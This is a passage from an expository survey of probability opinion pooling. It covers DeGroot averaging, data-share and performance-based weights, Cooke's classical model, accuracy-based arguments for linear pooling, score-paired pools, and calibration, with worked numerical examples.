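Each round multiplies the gap between the members by 0.4, so it shrinks to nothing. To find where they end up, look for weights w1 and w2 under which the average opinion is the same before and after a round. They must satisfy

w1 = 0.8w1 + 0.4w2 and w1 + w2 = 1,

which gives w1 = 2/3 and w2 = 1/3. The average with these weights is 0.7 at the start and in every later round, so it must also be the consensus. The same two weights apply to every event, so the members have arrived at a linear pool without anybody choosing its weights directly.

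The process leads to consensus from any starting opinions if, after some number of rounds, everyone's opinion depends partly on the same member's original opinion. *DeGroot model* states this condition in terms of the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it multiplies certain lists of opinions. Exactly one eigenvalue must have an absolute value of 1. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.4, so the condition holds. If two members give all their weight to each other, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the members swap opinions every round. The swapping would end if they also gave a little weight to their own opinions. If each gives all the weight to his own opinion, both eigenvalues are 1 and neither opinion changes.

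Lehrer defended the procedure as a matter of consistency. In his view, members who refuse to average are in effect giving everyone else a weight of zero, which is dogmatic if they think the others know something. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, find this argument partly persuasive. There is a tension in keeping both your estimate and your trust in the judgment of someone who disagrees with it, so one of the two should change.

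But Martini and colleagues also think Lehrer's argument assumes what it has to prove. Only people who have already accepted the model express their respect as weights in an average, so somebody who keeps their original probability need not have given anyone zero weight. People who want to compromise could use their weights in a geometric average instead. They conclude that the numbers in the matrix cannot justify any particular formula until somebody explains what those numbers measure.

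Repeated averaging is harder to defend than a single round. After one round, member 1's probability is 0.78, which already takes account of her respect for member 2. If nobody has learned anything since, another round counts the same respect again. Repetition also lets a member gain influence by giving others less weight. With two members, member 1's consensus weight is b/(a + b), where a is the weight she gives member 2 and b is the weight member 2 gives her. If she cuts a from 0.2 to 0.05, her consensus weight rises from 2/3 to 8/9 and the consensus moves from 0.7 to 0.83, although she knows no more than before.

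Lehrer and Wagner offered two accounts of the later rounds, which Martini and Sprenger (2015) discuss in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*. In the first, members circulate revised position papers after each round, much as experts in the Delphi method answer repeated questionnaires and see summaries of each other's answers. This makes sense if the papers contain new arguments, but then there is no reason to keep the weights fixed. In the second, later rounds bring in the members' skill at judging who is an expert, then their skill at judging who has that skill, and so on. Martini and Sprenger reply that nobody can rationally think fifth- or sixth-order expertise matters as much as knowing the subject.

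People may also respect others for their rank or confidence rather than their competence. Martini and Sprenger cite studies in which people's reputation for expertise differed substantially from their actual expertise. But in experiments with number and code-breaking puzzles, groups tended to give their better members more influence, and they did roughly as well as their best individual without knowing in advance who that was.

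Even a large group can reach an inaccurate consensus if its members' respect is concentrated on a few people. Suppose the members' initial estimates of a quantity have independent errors that average zero. According to *DeGroot learning*, the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows exactly when the weight of the most influential member shrinks towards zero. If one member keeps a third of the weight, a third of that member's error stays in the consensus however many people join.

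Hartmann, Martini and Sprenger (2009) use the model in *Consensual decision-making among epistemic peers* to define when group members treat each other as equals, and they prove a result that supports equal weights in such a group. With two members, the consensus weights are equal whenever a = b, even if both mostly trust themselves.

Mutual respect partly answers the charge. It explains who sets the weights and why members can accept them, which may be enough for a committee that needs a fair procedure. But it does not explain what the respect should be based on, and repeated averaging cannot improve weights that were wrong at the start. Martini and colleagues think the model works better for disagreements about values and preferences than for those about facts.

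### Weights as shares of data

Maynard-Reid and Chajewska give the weights a definite meaning for experts who have learned from cases. Suppose one doctor has treated 300 patients, of whom 30 had a certain complication. Another has treated 100 patients, and 30 of them had it too. If they report these frequencies as probabilities, their opinions are 0.1 and 0.3. Because the first doctor saw three quarters of the patients, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the pool is

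0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15.

This is exactly the frequency in the combined records, 60 out of 400. Equal weights would give 0.2.

Their first proposition, which they credit to earlier work by Winkler and Morris, covers any number of experts and worlds. If expert i has seen Mi of the M cases, then Mi × Pi(x) of that expert's cases were of type x. Adding these up for all the experts and dividing by M gives

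P(x) = (M1/M)P1(x) + ... + (Mn/M)Pn(x).

So a group that wants the opinion it would have formed from all the data should use linear pooling, with each expert's share of the data as the weight. Each expert has part of one large sample, and averaging with these weights gives the same result as combining the parts. The two doctors who tested one patient for an infection also had private evidence, but theirs was separate evidence about a single fact.

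This holds only if no two experts have seen the same case. If the second doctor's 100 patients were all among the first doctor's 300, the combined records would be just the first doctor's, and the right answer would be 0.1. The group must also know the shares, at least roughly. The records must be accurate and complete, and the experts must treat their cases as independent draws from one distribution.

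The doctors' records need to be complete because of the earlier problem with specialists. If the second doctor had recorded blood pressure for only half of her patients, her share of the data would differ between questions, and no single set of weights would recover all the combined frequencies. The shares also change when the question narrows, for example to patients over 60, which is a reason for the weights to change when a group conditionalises.

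If the experts work in different places and see different kinds of patients, the pool describes the mixed population their combined records come from. A national health service may want that probability, but a patient in the second doctor's town would do better to use the second doctor's.

Raw frequencies are unreliable when there are few cases. A doctor who has seen five patients without complications should not conclude that complications are impossible. A common Bayesian remedy is to start with some imaginary cases that represent a prior opinion, then add the real ones. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska's second proposition corrects the pool for this. Suppose expert i started with ki imaginary cases, distributed according to a prior Ri, and the group wants to start with k imaginary cases distributed according to R. If L is the linear pool with data shares as weights, the group's opinion should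 be

P(x) = [M × L(x) + k1(P1(x) − R1(x)) + ... + kn(Pn(x) − Rn(x)) + k × R(x)] / (M + k).

The terms with k1 to kn remove the experts' imaginary cases, and the last term in the square brackets adds the group's own. Suppose both doctors started with 20 imaginary patients, half of them with the complication. They report 40/320 = 0.125 and 40/120 = 0.333, and the linear pool is 0.177. If the group starts with the same 20 imaginary patients but counts them only once, its probability should be 70/420, or 0.167. With ten times as many real patients and the same frequencies, the linear pool would be 0.153 and the group's probability should be 0.152. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska conclude that when the experts have seen many cases, the group can ignore the priors and use the plain linear pool.

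### Tests on the Asia and Alarm networks

Maynard-Reid and Chajewska also tested the approach on Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network represents a distribution with a diagram showing which variables depend directly on which, and a table of each variable's probabilities given the variables it depends on. The linear pool of two networks usually has no simple diagram, so their algorithm searches for a simple network that fits the pool well. At each step, it tries adding, removing or reversing one link, takes the new probabilities from the pool, and keeps the change that most improves a score. The score rises with closeness of fit and falls with complexity. Because of the marginalisation property, the algorithm can pool the probabilities of a few variables at a time instead of building the whole joint distribution.

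The experiments used two standard networks. Alarm has 37 variables and comes from a system for monitoring patients in intensive care, while Asia is an artificial medical example with eight. Each run generated cases from the original network and divided them between two sources. Each source learned a network from its own cases, and the algorithm then combined the two networks, weighting each source by its true share of the data. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska measured the KL divergence of each combined network from the original and compared it with that of a network learned from all the cases together.

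On Asia, with 200 to 3,000 cases, the combined network was consistently better than either source's network and close to the one learned from all the data. On Alarm, with 200 to 20,000 cases, it also did fairly well, although software limits had forced a less thorough search. Dividing the cases unequally between the sources did not affect the algorithm's performance.

To study experts who work with different populations, the researchers adapted the Asia network to have one doctor in San Francisco, who sees fewer smokers, and another in Cincinnati, who sees fewer people who have visited Asia. Each doctor's network described the two populations together poorly, and the combined network was much closer.

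The scoring formula also needs the total number of cases, which a real group may have to guess. With 100 cases, the combined network still improved on the sources when the guess was between about 56 and 1,000. Lower guesses made the penalty for complexity too heavy, so the algorithm left out real dependences. With 10,000 cases, the guess could be further off without losing this improvement.

The researchers compared this with a simpler method, which draws artificial cases from each source's network and learns a network from those. The simpler method did worse than the sources themselves, often by a factor of ten. The linear pool avoids this added sampling noise because it uses the sources' probabilities directly.

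These conditions favour the method, because the sources had learned from separate samples and the algorithm always had the correct shares. The researchers varied the guess about the total number of cases but not the guesses about the shares, which are the weights. Wrong shares can change the result considerably. For the doctors with 300 and 100 patients, assuming equal numbers would raise the pooled probability from 0.15 to 0.2.

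For experts like these doctors, the data-share reading answers the objection completely. A doctor's weight depends on how many cases the doctor has seen, which anyone with the records can count. The reading helps much less with a panel of economists, whose opinions rest on theory and on many of the same papers. Nobody can say how many cases such an opinion is worth, or how many of those cases are already counted in a colleague's opinion.

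### Weights from past performance

A group that cannot count its members' data may still be able to check their forecasts. Suppose two forecasters have average Brier scores b1 and b2, and c is the average product of their errors, where an error is the probability minus the outcome. If the first forecaster has weight w, the pool's average Brier score is

w²b1 + (1 − w)²b2 + 2w(1 − w)c,

which is lowest when w = (b2 − c)/(b1 + b2 − 2c). This has the same form as the weight in *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools*.

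If b1 = 0.16, b2 = 0.20 and c = 0.12, the best weight for the first forecaster is 2/3. The pool then scores 0.147, which is better than either forecaster's own score. If their errors are more alike, so that c is 0.16, the first forecaster should get all the weight, although the second has nearly as good a record. *Calibration, sharpness and the weighting of experts in a linear opinion pool* examines when an expert should be given no weight.

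The gain from getting the weights right can be small. In the example with c = 0.12, equal weights score 0.150, only 0.003 worse than the best weights. If the group overestimates the difference between the forecasters and gives the better one a weight of 5/6, it also scores 0.150, and any higher weight does worse than equal weights. A short record can easily produce an error of this size. This helps to explain why elaborate pooling methods often fit noise in past data and do worse than simple linear pools, as *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* observes.

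There are several ways to turn a track record into weights. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz (2018) argue for basing them on regret, which is how much better the group would have done by following a given member instead of the pool. Others treat the weights as probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. Genest and McConway prove a long-run result showing that the starting weights then need careful thought. For example, a member who starts with a weight of zero never gains any influence, however good their forecasts are, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the existing weight by some factor after each outcome.

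The best-known procedure for weighting a panel of experts is risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical model. It is meant for questions about quantities, such as the failure rate of a valve. For each quantity, each expert gives three values that they think it has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The experts answer both the questions of interest and calibration questions from their field, to which the organisers know the answers or soon will.

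A well-calibrated expert should find about 5% of the answers below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would by chance miss these percentages by at least as much as the actual expert did. It is computed from the KL divergence between the observed and expected percentages. The information score is higher for experts who concentrate their probability in narrow ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts whose calibration score is below a threshold get no weight.

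Suppose Ada and Ben answer 20 calibration questions. Two correct answers fall below Ada's ranges, two fall above them, and eight fall in each of the two intervals within them. For Ben, four fall below, four fall above, and six fall in each interval. Ada's calibration score is about 0.62 and Ben's is about 0.006. Even if Ben's information score is twice as high, Ada gets 98% of the weight, because her ranges contained 16 of the answers and his only 12. The method therefore often gives nearly all the weight to one or two experts, and a few unlucky answers can leave an expert with almost no influence.

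Because the organisers choose the weights to suit the calibration questions, a fair test has to use other questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reanalysed 33 studies. They set the weights with 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested the pool on the rest. On a score combining calibration and information, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 studies. The advantage came from narrower distributions, since the equally weighted pools were better calibrated on the new questions. Cooke helped to run this evaluation, and it used the same kind of combined score that the method uses to set weights. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the weights carry over to new questions than that the score is the right one.

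Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the data to 530 experts. They used the median of each pooled distribution as a point prediction and found that Cooke's weights gave better predictions than equal weights. They also randomly reassigned answers among the experts within each panel and found that luck could not account for the differences in the experts' performance. This matters because weights based on a record are pointless unless some experts are persistently better than others.

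A group that has suitable test questions can use performance weights, which are based on how well each expert answers them. The organisers can publish the formula beforehand, and anyone can check the calculation. But the group has to assume that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real ones. This is reasonable if both sets of questions concern, for example, the same kind of valve. It is much more doubtful if the real question is about the next fifty years, because the test questions all have answers that are already known.

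### Weights as judgements of reliability

Romeijn looks for the weight among the beliefs of the person who does the averaging. Suppose Raquel gives a claim S probability r and learns that Quassim gives it probability q. She moves to wq + (1 − w)r. For this to agree with Bayes' rule, Quassim's reporting q must be more or less likely, depending on whether S is true, by the following factors:

if S is true: 1 − w + wq/r

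if S is false: 1 − w + w(1 − q)/(1 − r).

These factors are relative to how probable she thought the report was overall. They also require that the opinions she expects from Quassim before she hears from him average out to her own.

To interpret the formulas, Romeijn considers the case where Quassim is nearly certain one way or the other and effectively reports "true" or "false". Raquel must then expect him to report "true" with probability r. Multiplying r by the two factors with q = 1 shows that he reports "true" with probability r(1 − w) + w if S is true, and r(1 − w) if S is false. The difference is w, so the weight is how much more likely Quassim is to call S true when it is true than when it is false. Romeijn calls this truth-conduciveness, a notion he takes from work on when juries reach correct verdicts.

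This suggests a way to find the weight. Raquel imagines that Quassim has little doubt about S, then estimates how probable it is that he will call S false if it is true, and true if it is false. If her estimates are 0.3 and 0.2, her weight for him is 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. With r = 0.4, if he reports "true", Bayes' rule gives 0.28/(0.28 + 0.12) = 0.7, and averaging also gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If he reports "false", both methods give 0.2.

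Romeijn proposes that Raquel can keep using this weight when Quassim is less certain, just as a probability revealed by somebody's bets also applies when they are not betting. But the weight then no longer simply equals truth-conduciveness. If Raquel expects Quassim's opinion to be spread evenly below r and evenly above it, the difference between the two probabilities of an opinion above r is only w/2.

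For two people and one claim, this reading meets both demands of the charge because it connects the weight to beliefs that Raquel can state. It is less clear whether it does so with more people. Romeijn shows that a pool of several opinions can be split into steps that add one person at a time, but the weights in those steps depend on the order in which people are added.

The condition that Raquel must expect Quassim to agree with her on average is also very restrictive. Suppose she thinks he has a 10% chance of error whether S is true or false, so his weight is 0.8. If her probability is 0.5, averaging agrees with Bayes' rule, and a report of "true" raises it to 0.9. But if S is a rare disease to which she gives a probability of 0.1, she should expect him to report it 18% of the time, rather than the 10% the condition requires, and half of those reports will be false alarms. When he does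 report it, Bayes' rule raises her probability to 0.5, while averaging raises it to 0.82. For averaging to stay correct, she would have to think that his error rates change with her opinion. If she knows the error rates, she can apply Bayes' rule directly and does not need a weight.

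## Accuracy and distance as arguments for averaging

Whatever the weights mean, averaging has the advantage that the pool's Brier score is never worse than the weighted average of its members' scores. This is true of each individual forecast, whether or not the event happens and however bad the members are.

### Beating the average member

Let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let p be the pooled probability. Member i's error, pi − o, is the sum of pi − p and p − o. Squaring it, multiplying by the member's weight and adding up over all members gives

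w1(p1 − o)² + ... + wn(pn − o)² = (p − o)² + [w1(p1 − p)² + ... + wn(pn − p)²].

The cross terms cancel because the forecasts' weighted deviations from their weighted average sum to zero. The left side is the members' average Brier score, (p − o)² is the pool's score, and the square brackets contain the variance of the forecasts. The pool's score is therefore the members' average score minus the variance of their forecasts.

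Suppose the climate experts who gave 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 have equal weights, and the warming happens. Their Brier scores are 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, which average about 0.277. The pool scores 0.25, which is better than the average by the variance of the three probabilities, about 0.027. If the warming does not happen, the scores of 0.49 and 0.09 swap, and the pool is better by the same amount.

Elkin and Pettigrew present the result as the Diversity Prediction Theorem, which also applies to estimates of quantities. In their example, three visitors to a county fair guess that a prize marrow weighs 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, and it weighs 91. Their squared errors are 81, 9 and 4, which average 31.3. The average guess is 95.7, and its squared error is 21.8. This is lower than the visitors' average squared error, as the theorem guarantees, but two of the three visitors had smaller errors.

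The pool can beat its best member over several events, but not on a single yes/no event, because no average is closer to 0 or 1 than the closest of the probabilities in it. Suppose one forecaster gives two events 0.9 and 0.3, another gives them 0.3 and 0.9, and both events happen. Each forecaster has an average score of 0.25, while the pool gives 0.6 both times and scores 0.16. In general, the pool beats its best member when the average variance of the forecasts is larger than the gap between the members' average score and the best member's. This condition is easier to meet when the members have similar records but often disagree. A panel with one excellent forecaster and nine poor ones should follow the excellent one if it can identify that forecaster.

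Elkin and Pettigrew apply the theorem to a local official who knows nothing about housing and consults several experts. Averaging the experts' opinions is more accurate on average than picking one expert at random. They also prove that when the true value could be any number, only the equally weighted average is guaranteed to do at least as well as a random pick. But the outcome of a yes/no event can only be 0 or 1, so other methods can also have this guarantee. For the climate experts, any probability between about 0.474 and 0.526 beats the experts' average score of 0.277 whatever happens. The average of their probabilities has the largest guaranteed gain, because any higher probability does worse if the event doesn't happen and any lower one does worse if it does.

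### The closest opinion to the members'

Another argument treats the pool as the opinion closest to the members' opinions. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three executives whose company is being sued. The case depends on how probable the executive team thought it was that its actions would cause harm. If the executives' opinions differ, no single probability can match them all, but they could fairly object to one that is further from their opinions than necessary.

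If distance means squared difference, the linear pool p is the opinion closest on average to the members' opinions. This follows from replacing the outcome o in the Brier identity with a candidate opinion q. The members' average squared distance from q is then the variance of their opinions plus (p − q)², which is lowest when q = p.

KL divergence gives two answers, because it depends on the order of the distributions. Koliander and colleagues report both results. Let P be the linear pool and Q any candidate. Since log[Pi(x)/Q(x)] = log[Pi(x)/P(x)] + log[P(x)/Q(x)], and the members' probabilities average to P,

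w1KL(P1||Q) + ... + wnKL(Pn||Q) = [w1KL(P1||P) + ... + wnKL(Pn||P)] + KL(P||Q).

Only KL(P||Q) depends on the candidate, and it is 0 when Q = P. The linear pool therefore minimises the weighted sum of KL(Pi||Q).

Now let G be the geometric pool, so that G(x) = c × P1(x)^w1 × ... × Pn(x)^wn. Taking logarithms gives

log G(x) = log c + [w1 log P1(x) + ... + wn log Pn(x)],

and substituting this into the sum of the reversed divergences gives

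w1KL(Q||P1) + ... + wnKL(Q||Pn) = KL(Q||G) + log c.

The geometric pool minimises this sum, because KL(Q||G) is 0 when Q = G.

The formula for log G(x) also implies that the geometric pool never has a worse log score than its members have on average. If x is the true world, the pool's log score is the members' average log score plus log c. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean, so the products add up to at most 1 before rescaling, and c is at least 1. The pool's gain over the average is log c, which is never negative and is the same in every world.

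The linear pool is the best compromise from the members' points of view, because it minimises the loss in log score that they expect, on average, from replacing their own opinions with it. KL(Q||Pi) is the loss that somebody who believed Q would expect from using member i's opinion, Pi, instead. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* explains that the geometric pool is the Q that, if it were correct, would make the members least wrong on average.

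The order of the arguments also explains why a single member can veto a world in the geometric pool but not in the linear pool. KL(Pi||Q) is infinite if Q gives 0 to a world that member i considers possible, so the linear pool has to give every such world positive probability. KL(Q||Pi) is infinite if Q gives positive probability to a world that member i rules out, so the geometric pool has to give that world 0.

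*Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (Vo and Valera, 2026) illustrates the difference between linear and geometric pooling with three experts whose distributions are bell curves. Along one axis, the means are 0, 1 and 4, and the variances are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. The linear pool spreads over all three curves. With equal weights, the geometric pool is a single bell curve with mean 2.5 and variance 0.35. The third expert's confidence pulls it away from the other two, who nearly agree, and its peak is at least 1.9 of each expert's own standard deviations from that expert's mean.

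Vo and Valera prefer to average the square roots of the densities, then square and rescale the result. This minimises a symmetric distance and puts more probability near the two experts who nearly agree. Koliander and colleagues describe a family of such rules, which average some power α of the densities. Linear pooling has α = 1, and geometric pooling is the limit as α approaches 0. Each rule gives the closest opinion by some measure of divergence, so closeness supports linear pooling only if there is a reason to prefer its measure.

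### Pettigrew's argument

Pettigrew avoids having to choose one measure. His argument for linear pooling has three premises.

1. A group's opinion is better the more accurate it is, and its accuracy is measurable by a score that is additive, continuous and strictly proper.
2. If every member expects one opinion to be more accurate than another, the other cannot be the group's opinion.
3. If an opinion is not a weighted average of the members' opinions, there is a weighted average that every member expects to be more accurate. If it is a weighted average, there is no alternative that every member expects to be at least as accurate.

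The group's opinion must therefore be a weighted average. An additive score sums the scores for the separate events, and a continuous one never jumps when a probability changes slightly. Under a strictly proper score, everyone expects their own probabilities to score better than any others.

The two members in the earlier example, who gave three worlds probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), have a geometric pool of about (0.274, 0.363, 0.363) and a linear pool of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Under a Brier score summed over the worlds, a member expects to lose the squared distance between their own opinion and the one they use instead. Each member's expected loss is 0.188 with the geometric pool and 0.180 with the linear pool. Under the log score, the expected losses are 0.268 and 0.253. Both members prefer the linear pool under either score, although the differences are small.

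Premise 3 is a theorem whose proof is easiest to picture with squared distance. The weighted averages of three members' opinions form a triangle with those opinions at its corners. From any point outside the triangle, moving to the nearest point of the triangle brings the group closer to all three corners. If Q is a weighted average, the Brier identity shows that moving to another opinion R increases the members' weighted average squared distance by the squared distance between Q and R, so at least one member must be further away. Pettigrew extends the proof to other scores with Bregman divergences, which generalise squared distance and share both properties.

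The philosopher Sarah Moss had already derived linear pooling from scores. For each candidate group opinion, she took a weighted average of the members' expectations of its inaccuracy, then chose the candidate with the lowest average. Pettigrew objects that this assumes averaging is the right way to combine expectations, which is close to what she set out to prove. His own premise 2 uses only comparisons on which all members agree.

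### Objections to the premises

The argument depends on strict propriety. Suppose the group measured inaccuracy by absolute error, the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.4 expects an absolute error of 0.48 from reporting 0.4 but only 0.40 from reporting 0. If three members give an event 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, they all expect 0 to be the most accurate opinion, so premise 2 would rule out every average of their opinions.

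Pettigrew defends strict propriety with an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose you know that an event has a chance of exactly 0.4, so that 0.4 is the only rational probability. If you measured accuracy by absolute error, you would expect to become more accurate by switching from 0.4 to 0, even without new evidence. Switching would be irrational, so absolute error must be the wrong measure. Pettigrew acknowledges that this defence needs cases in which the evidence makes only one probability rational, but a known chance seems to be such a case.

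It is harder to justify his assumption that all members use the same score for the group. The two specialists from the previous section gave three worlds probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Suppose each uses a Brier score but counts errors about their own specialty, x or y, ten times as heavily as other errors. Each then expects the equally weighted pool (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to score 0.44 worse than their own opinion, and (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) to score only about 0.30 worse. Both scores are strictly proper, yet premise 2 rules out the linear pool because both specialists prefer an opinion that is not a weighted average of theirs.

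Premise 2 also gives the wrong answer when members have private evidence. The combined evidence of the two doctors who each report 0.9 after separate tests supports 0.988, but both doctors expect 0.9 to be more accurate. Pettigrew accepts such cases and limits his argument to summaries of what the members think. In his example, two historians in different archives each find one of two documents that together would prove a controversial theory. Each doubts that the other has found anything, so a summary of their opinions gives the theory a low probability. To summarise what members know together, he suggests that they learn each other's opinions and update before pooling. Both doctors would then move to 0.988, so their average would also be 0.988.

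Even if the premises hold, the conclusion is weaker than linear pooling with fixed weights. It requires only that the group's opinion in each profile be some weighted average of the members' opinions, and the weights can change from profile to profile. For a single yes/no event, any probability between the members' lowest and highest meets this condition, including the median and the geometric pool.

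### A pooling rule for each score

Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden argue in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* that the choice of score should guide the choice of pooling rule. For a yes/no event, they look at a forecaster's exposure, which is how much better the forecaster scores if the event happens than if it does not. With probability p, the exposure under the two scores is

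Brier score: p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

log score: log p − log(1 − p) = log[p/(1 − p)].

Every proper score for yes/no events has a matching pool, whose exposure equals the weighted average of the members' exposures. For the Brier score, this means averaging the probabilities, which gives the linear pool. For the log score, it means averaging the logarithms of the odds, which gives the geometric pool.

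We match exposures to guarantee a gain. Suppose you hire several experts, pay each their weight times their score, and receive the score of the forecast you submit. If your exposure matches theirs, your profit is the same whether or not the event happens. No other forecast can guarantee as much. If another forecast did at least as well in both cases, someone who believed the paired pool would expect to lose nothing by reporting that forecast instead, which is impossible under a strictly proper score.

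In one of their examples, three weather models give a hurricane a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of hitting Miami. With equal weights, the linear pool is 35% and the geometric pool is about 31%. The table shows how much each pool improves on the models' average score.

| | Hurricane hits | Hurricane misses |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, linear pool | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Brier score, geometric pool | 0.007 | 0.094 |
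| Log score, linear pool | 0.299 | 0.102 |
| Log score, geometric pool | 0.166 | 0.166 |

These guarantees give forecasters an opportunity to collude. If a client pays the three forecasters by Brier score, they can all agree to report 35%, which improves their combined score by 0.195 whatever the hurricane does.

Neyman and Roughgarden regard the choice of a score as a value judgement. The log score treats probabilities of 1% and 0.1% as very different, while the Brier score treats them as nearly the same. A hurricane forecaster may need the distinction, since a 1% chance of a major hurricane can justify preparations that a 0.1% chance does not. If a model with good information gives 0.1% and one with poor information gives 20%, the linear pool is about 10% and the geometric pool is about 1.6%, which is much closer to the better model's probability. By contrast, a political consultant looking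 for close races loses little by confusing 0.1% with 1%, so the Brier score and linear pooling are reasonable choices.

The hurricane example works because the more confident model is also better informed. If the model that gives 0.1% omits an important cause of hurricanes, the geometric pool of 1.6% is dangerously low. We cannot tell from the score which model to trust.

A score also does not determine what to believe. Both scores are proper, so someone who thinks the chance of a hit is 35% should report 35% under either. In the simulation of alternative readings by Tammet and colleagues, linear pooling beat geometric pooling on log score because the average was the correct probability. Pairing a pooling method with a score is useful mainly to people who have no view of their own and want the largest guaranteed gain.

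If the aim is only to score no worse than the members do on average, linear pooling is more versatile than geometric pooling. It always does this under the Brier score, and also under the log score because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. Geometric pooling can fail under the Brier score. If two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5 and it happens, their average Brier score is 0.615, while their geometric pool of about 0.09 scores a worse 0.826. Linear pooling can fail under some other proper scores, such as the spherical score. This score divides the probability given to what happened by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, and higher is better. If the forecasts are 0 and 0.2 and the event happens, their average spherical score is 0.121, while their linear pool of 0.1 scores 0.110.

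Using the pool paired with its score also helps a group learn its weights, because any weights that are locally best are also best overall, so the group can find them through small improvements. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that if the score is also bounded, a simple method that adjusts the weights after every outcome does almost as well in the long run as the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. After T forecasts, the average shortfall is at most proportional to 1/√T. The result covers the Brier score with linear pooling but not the log score, which has no lower limit.

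*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) repeats the pairing and observes that people use linear pooling far more often than geometric pooling, although both scores are common. If the pairing is a good guide, many people who judge forecasts by log score combine them with the wrong rule.

### Agents who gain by joining a group

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) prove a theorem about linear pooling in which probabilities describe what agents want. They represent each agent i by a probability distribution Pᵢ over the outcomes it tends to bring about, and a larger agent, such as a language model with several personas, by a pool of smaller agents' distributions. Agent i's utility from outcome x is log Pᵢ(x). They chose this function because training rewards language models for the log probability they give to text.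 An agent benefits from joining a group if its expected utility is higher when outcomes follow the group's distribution P than when they follow its own.

The theorem concerns linear pools in which every agent has a positive weight. It says that no such pool can leave every agent at least as well off as before and one of them better off. The proof uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a distribution is:

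H(P) = −[the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × log P(x)].

Agent i's expected utility is −H(Pi) on its own and −H(P) − KL(P||Pi) in the group. Its gain from joining is therefore

H(Pi) − H(P) − KL(P||Pi).

The weighted average of all the agents' gains is

[w1H(P1) + ... + wnH(Pn)] − H(P) − [w1KL(P||P1) + ... + wnKL(P||Pn)].

Entropy is strictly concave, which means that an average of different distributions has more entropy than those distributions have on average. So H(P) exceeds the first square bracket unless all the agents have the same distribution. KL divergence is never negative, so the weighted average gain is negative when the agents differ. It would be positive if somebody gained and nobody lost, so that can't happen. If the agents all have the same distribution, all the gains are zero.

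Geometric pooling can benefit everyone when there are at least three outcomes. In the following example, which uses a construction from Lee and colleagues, two agents with equal weights are choosing dinner.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 |
| Curry | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.0505 | 0.011 |
| Fish | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.0505 | 0.011 |

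Each agent has an expected utility of −0.333 alone, −0.561 in the linear pool and −0.204 in the geometric pool. Under linear pooling, each agent gets the other's second choice, which it strongly dislikes, about 5% of the time. Geometric pooling almost never selects either second choice and selects pizza more often. With only two outcomes, geometric pooling cannot help everyone either, because the pool lies between the agents' probabilities. One agent gains and the other loses if they favour the same outcome, and both lose if they favour different outcomes.

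Unanimous benefit compares the group's outcomes with those each agent would bring about alone, so it is only of interest when the agents differ. It is a different condition from unanimity preservation, which linear pooling satisfies and which concerns only members who already agree. The theorem is also consistent with the earlier result that linear pooling respects unanimous preferences between bets, because that result assumes all members share one utility function, while here each agent has its own.

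The theorem matters for agents whose probabilities express their goals, but it gives a panel of forecasters little reason to avoid averaging. A forecaster who gives a hurricane a 70% chance of hitting does not want it to hit, and the panel's choice of pooling rule does not affect its path. If the test is instead whether every forecaster expects to improve their log score by adopting the pool, every pooling rule fails when they disagree, because the log score is strictly proper and each forecaster therefore expects to do best with their own probabilities.

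## Calibration and performance in forecasting

A linear pool's Brier score is never worse than its members' average score, but its probabilities can still be systematically wrong. Suppose an event has probability 0.9 if two fair coins both land heads, 0.5 if only one does and 0.1 if neither does. Two forecasters each see a different coin. A forecaster who sees heads gives the event a probability of (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, because the other coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. A forecaster who sees tails gives it 0.3. Both are calibrated, because the event happens 70% of the time when they say 0.7 and 30% when they say 0.3. But when both coins land heads, both forecasters say 0.7, so the pool also gives 0.7, although the event's probability is 0.9. When both land tails, the pool gives 0.3 instead of 0.1.

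| Coins | How often | Forecasts | Average | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1/4 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| One head | 1/2 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No heads | 1/4 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The average is not calibrated. When it is 0.7, the event happens 90% of the time, and when it is 0.3, the event happens 10% of the time. Changing the weights or using geometric pooling would not help, because both forecasters give 0.7 after two heads, and any rule that keeps a probability they agree on must also give 0.7.

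The average is still more accurate than either forecaster. Its expected Brier score is 0.19, compared with 0.21 for each of them and 0.17 for somebody who sees both coins. Calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Somebody who ignored the coins and always said 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but have a worse score, 0.25.

### Why averaging loses calibration

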